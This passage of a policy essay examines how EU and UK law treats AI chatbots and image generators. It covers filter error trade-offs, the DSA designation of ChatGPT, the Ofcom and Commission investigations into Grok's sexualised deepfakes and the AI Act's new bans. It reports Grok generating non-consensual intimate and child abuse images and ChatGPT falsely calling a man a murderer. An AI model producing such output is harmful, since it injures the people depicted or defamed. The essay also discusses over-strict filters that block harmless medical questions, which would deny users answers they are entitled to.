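*Governing Online Speech* (2021), by the legal scholar evelyn douek, sets out the reasoning behind such rules. Courts usually treat a speech dispute as a single case with a right answer. A platform makes millions of decisions a day and will get some wrong, so anyone who writes its rules also chooses which mistakes will be common. In douek's view, they should make that choice openly, weighing the interests at stake and the probability of each kind of error.

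Suppose an image generator receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them ask for an intimate image of a real person without consent. The provider can set its filter in two ways:

| Filter setting | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: blocks 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of the rest | 100 | about 1,000 |
| Strict: blocks 99% of harmful requests and 2% of the rest | 10 | about 20,000 |

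The strict setting blocks about 210 more harmless requests for each harmful image it prevents. That seems acceptable when the harmless requests are for holiday pictures, but it would be much harder to justify if they were questions about medicines from people who needed an answer.

Platforms made a similar choice early in the Covid pandemic, when they sent human moderators home and relied more on software. YouTube warned that it would wrongly remove more videos. In total, it took down over 11 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, nearly twice as many as in the first.

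Critics reply that people have rights as individuals. Someone whose lawful post disappears, or whose face appears in a fake sexual image, gains nothing from learning that the error rate was acceptable. A regulator that inspects procedures may also reward good paperwork. And a company that fears a fine for leaving up illegal posts will tend to remove lawful ones too, because nobody is likely to fine it for that. The British lawyer Graham Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that supporters of the Act, the UK's equivalent of the DSA, call enforcement too slow and cautious, while its critics object to "baked-in over-removal".

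The objection about over-removal is weaker for chatbots, because a refusal doesn't delete anyone's writing, although it can still deprive the user of useful information. The objection about individual rights is just as strong for chatbots as for platforms. Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, needed a remedy for that answer whatever the model's average error rate was. Douek's argument is a good guide to setting a filter, but injured people still need a way to complain.

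### When there is nothing to take down

A notice under Article 16 is designed for cases where the illegal item is stored somewhere and removing it ends the harm. A chatbot's answer in a private conversation may exist only in the user's history and the provider's logs. Deleting it doesn't stop the model from writing a similar answer for the next user. Platforms can block copies of a known abuse image by comparing digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. A notice about a chatbot is therefore most useful as a report of a fault that the provider should investigate.

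It is also disputed whether Article 16 covers such answers. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided, but a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model. An image that Grok posts publicly on X is an easier case, because X stores it and shows it to other users like any other post.

The Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules by another route, designating it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to users' questions, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

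The scope of this designation is uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the new duties attach to ChatGPT's search function, which only some of ChatGPT's EU users use (159.1 million people). If the duties stop at search, OpenAI would have to assess the risk that ChatGPT repeats a dangerous dose from a website, but perhaps not the risk that the model produces the same dose without searching. Users can't always tell the two apart. The designation also leaves a gap for individuals, because the notice procedure in Article 16 binds hosting services, not search engines as such. OpenAI could have to assess the risk of defamation across the whole service without having to offer that procedure to each defamed person.

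The UK's Online Safety Act draws similar lines. It requires services to have "systems and processes" that protect users from illegal content, as Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, explains. Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces it, describes how coverage depends on the way a chatbot works:

| What the chatbot does | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Lets users share its output with other users | Shared output covered |
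| Searches several websites or databases to answer | Search content covered |
| Can generate pornography | Age checks required |
| None of these | Not covered |

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on closing this gap. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots with similar risks can currently have different legal protections. Ministers are asking how, rather than whether, to extend the Act, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). They propose a new category of AI services that Ofcom would supervise. The department says providers would have to assess how likely their services are to generate illegal content and reduce that likelihood. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to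 put regulations before Parliament later that year.

The new rules will rest on a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* notes that this power could reach any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, but that the changes cover only illegal conduct. Recommending too many painkillers by mistake is not normally a crime, so the rare error that could damage someone's liver would probably remain outside the Act even after the government closes the gap.

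### Official action over Grok

The sexualised images that Grok produced in large numbers from late December 2025 became the first major test of how these laws apply to generated content. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It cited widespread reports that people were using Grok on X to create and share images that might amount to intimate image abuse or child sexual abuse material. X then said it had added safeguards. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

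Ofcom describes its job as judging whether platforms have taken "appropriate steps" to protect people, and it does not tell them which posts to delete. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and removed it quickly. Ofcom doesn't need to establish how many of Grok's images were illegal, although a high share would make it harder for X to argue that its measures were proportionate.

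Ofcom has since narrowed the case. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that some pornography behind X's age gate had remained accessible to unverified accounts under specific conditions. This flaw had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the duties that specifically protect children, without making any findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional decision against X. It can ultimately fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

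Ofcom could not investigate illegal images made in Grok's separate app and website, because that service fell outside the relevant duties. If the same model made the same image on X and in the app, only the image on X would come under Ofcom's illegal-content rules. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It is looking at whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful altered images, so its case covers how they developed Grok as well as what X displayed.

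The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform. The investigation was still open in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system.

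A failure to assess risk is stronger evidence of a systemic failing than any single image, because a company can't reduce a risk it has never assessed. Other evidence in the article needs more caution. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is the central estimate from CCDH's sample, not a minimum. Some of the sexualised images CCDH counted may also not meet the legal definition. The article also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A small team suggests neglect but doesn't show which safeguards were missing.

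Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster, temporarily blocking Grok in January 2026 without first completing the kind of inquiry that Ofcom and the Commission must conduct. A temporary block stops the harm quickly, but it also prevents all harmless uses and doesn't establish what the provider should have done.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise the EU rules more broadly in *Targeted and Ignored*, an audit of sexual deepfakes of politicians. They object that the rules take effect only after the harm, rely on victims to find and report images, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small sites. Their headline finding is that about one in six women in the European Parliament is depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. That figure includes women whose names appeared on pages linking to image tools, or in search results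 whose content may never have existed. The researchers found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women. Their criticism holds even on the lower figure, because a duty to assess systemic risks does nothing about small sites it doesn't cover.

### The new bans in the AI Act

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited certain AI systems that generate sexual material. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to add two prohibitions. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material. Unlike the DSA's systemic duties, these bans apply to the system that generates the material, regardless of the system's size or whether anyone shares the result.

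A single forbidden output does not put the provider in breach. Selling or supplying a system is prohibited in only two situations:

- The system is intended to generate such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

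The first situation covers "nudify" apps, which are made to undress people in photos. An authority does not need to show a failure rate for these apps, because they produce forbidden images by design. General image generators fall under the second situation, and an authority must prove both of its parts. A system is therefore lawful if it sometimes produces forbidden images despite adequate safeguards, or if its safeguards are poor but nobody could foreseeably get it to produce such images.

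Organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the compromise text from May, explains in its preamble that the ban does not cover accidental generation. A designer who asks for a beach scene and gets a forbidden image has not used the system in a prohibited way.

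The word "reproducible" is hard to apply to a model whose outputs vary randomly. If a foreseeable request produces a forbidden image once in 10,000 attempts, a short retest will almost certainly miss it, yet a million such requests a month will produce about 100 forbidden images. The regulation doesn't specify how many attempts an investigator should make. Its purpose is to protect the people depicted, so it would make sense to ask whether the outcome recurs at the scale of actual use. Otherwise a provider could escape the ban by making failures rare per request, even if they still harmed many people.

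The preamble to the compromise text is not binding, but it gives more guidance on safeguards. It mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. "Sufficiently reduce" allows some risk to remain, while the binding provision requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" such material. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider should have test results to show, and that copying its competitors' filters is not enough.

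The ban on intimate images also covers less than the public argument over Grok did. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so an altered photo of an adult in a bikini would usually be lawful under this provision. CCDH's estimate of three million images included such pictures, so it doesn't show how many would count towards a breach today. The ban doesn't apply to images made before December.

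The Commission's AI Office enforces the bans against AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, and generally against chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model. Grok fits both descriptions. Vergnolle doubts whether new bans are better than vigorous enforcement of the existing rules. That doubt is fair for images on X, but the DSA applies much less clearly to Grok's separate app, which the new bans cover directly.

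### Harms for which no rate is tolerated

Hardly anyone would accept any rate of child sexual abuse material as tolerable, and criminal law doesn't set one. In the UK it is an offence to possess even one such image, whether or not a computer made it. Under the AI Act, a provider's compliance nevertheless depends on its safeguards. This is defensible because no finite test can prove that a large image generator will never fail. Also, if any failure put a provider in breach, it would gain little legally from making failures rarer.

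"Adequate safeguards" could come to mean a tolerable failure rate that nobody has stated. Suppose a provider tests its model with representative attempts to obtain forbidden images and sees no failures in enough attempts to support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. If users make 100,000 similar attempts a month, the model could still produce nearly 100 forbidden images in that time. An authority that accepts the test accepts that possibility, even if it publicly insists on zero.

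A regulator can reduce the danger by setting a high standard for what is reasonable. An image service can refuse to undress photos of real people with very little loss to its other users, whereas a provider of medical advice can't block every question about doses without harming people who need answers. A strict filter setting, or a complete ban on editing certain kinds of photo, is therefore easy to justify for an image service, even if it blocks many harmless requests.

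The regulation expects providers to correct misuse that people observe or report, so one credible report of a harmful image should be enough to start an investigation and a repair, even though it doesn't prove a breach. If the same method still produces such images a month later, the provider can no longer call them unforeseen.

Testing these safeguards raises a legal problem, because a tester who gets past them has created illegal material. The preamble in the compromise text says the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate compliance testing where national law provides a defence. In a country without a clear defence, testers would risk prosecution, and regulators would have to rely on whatever evidence the provider could lawfully collect.
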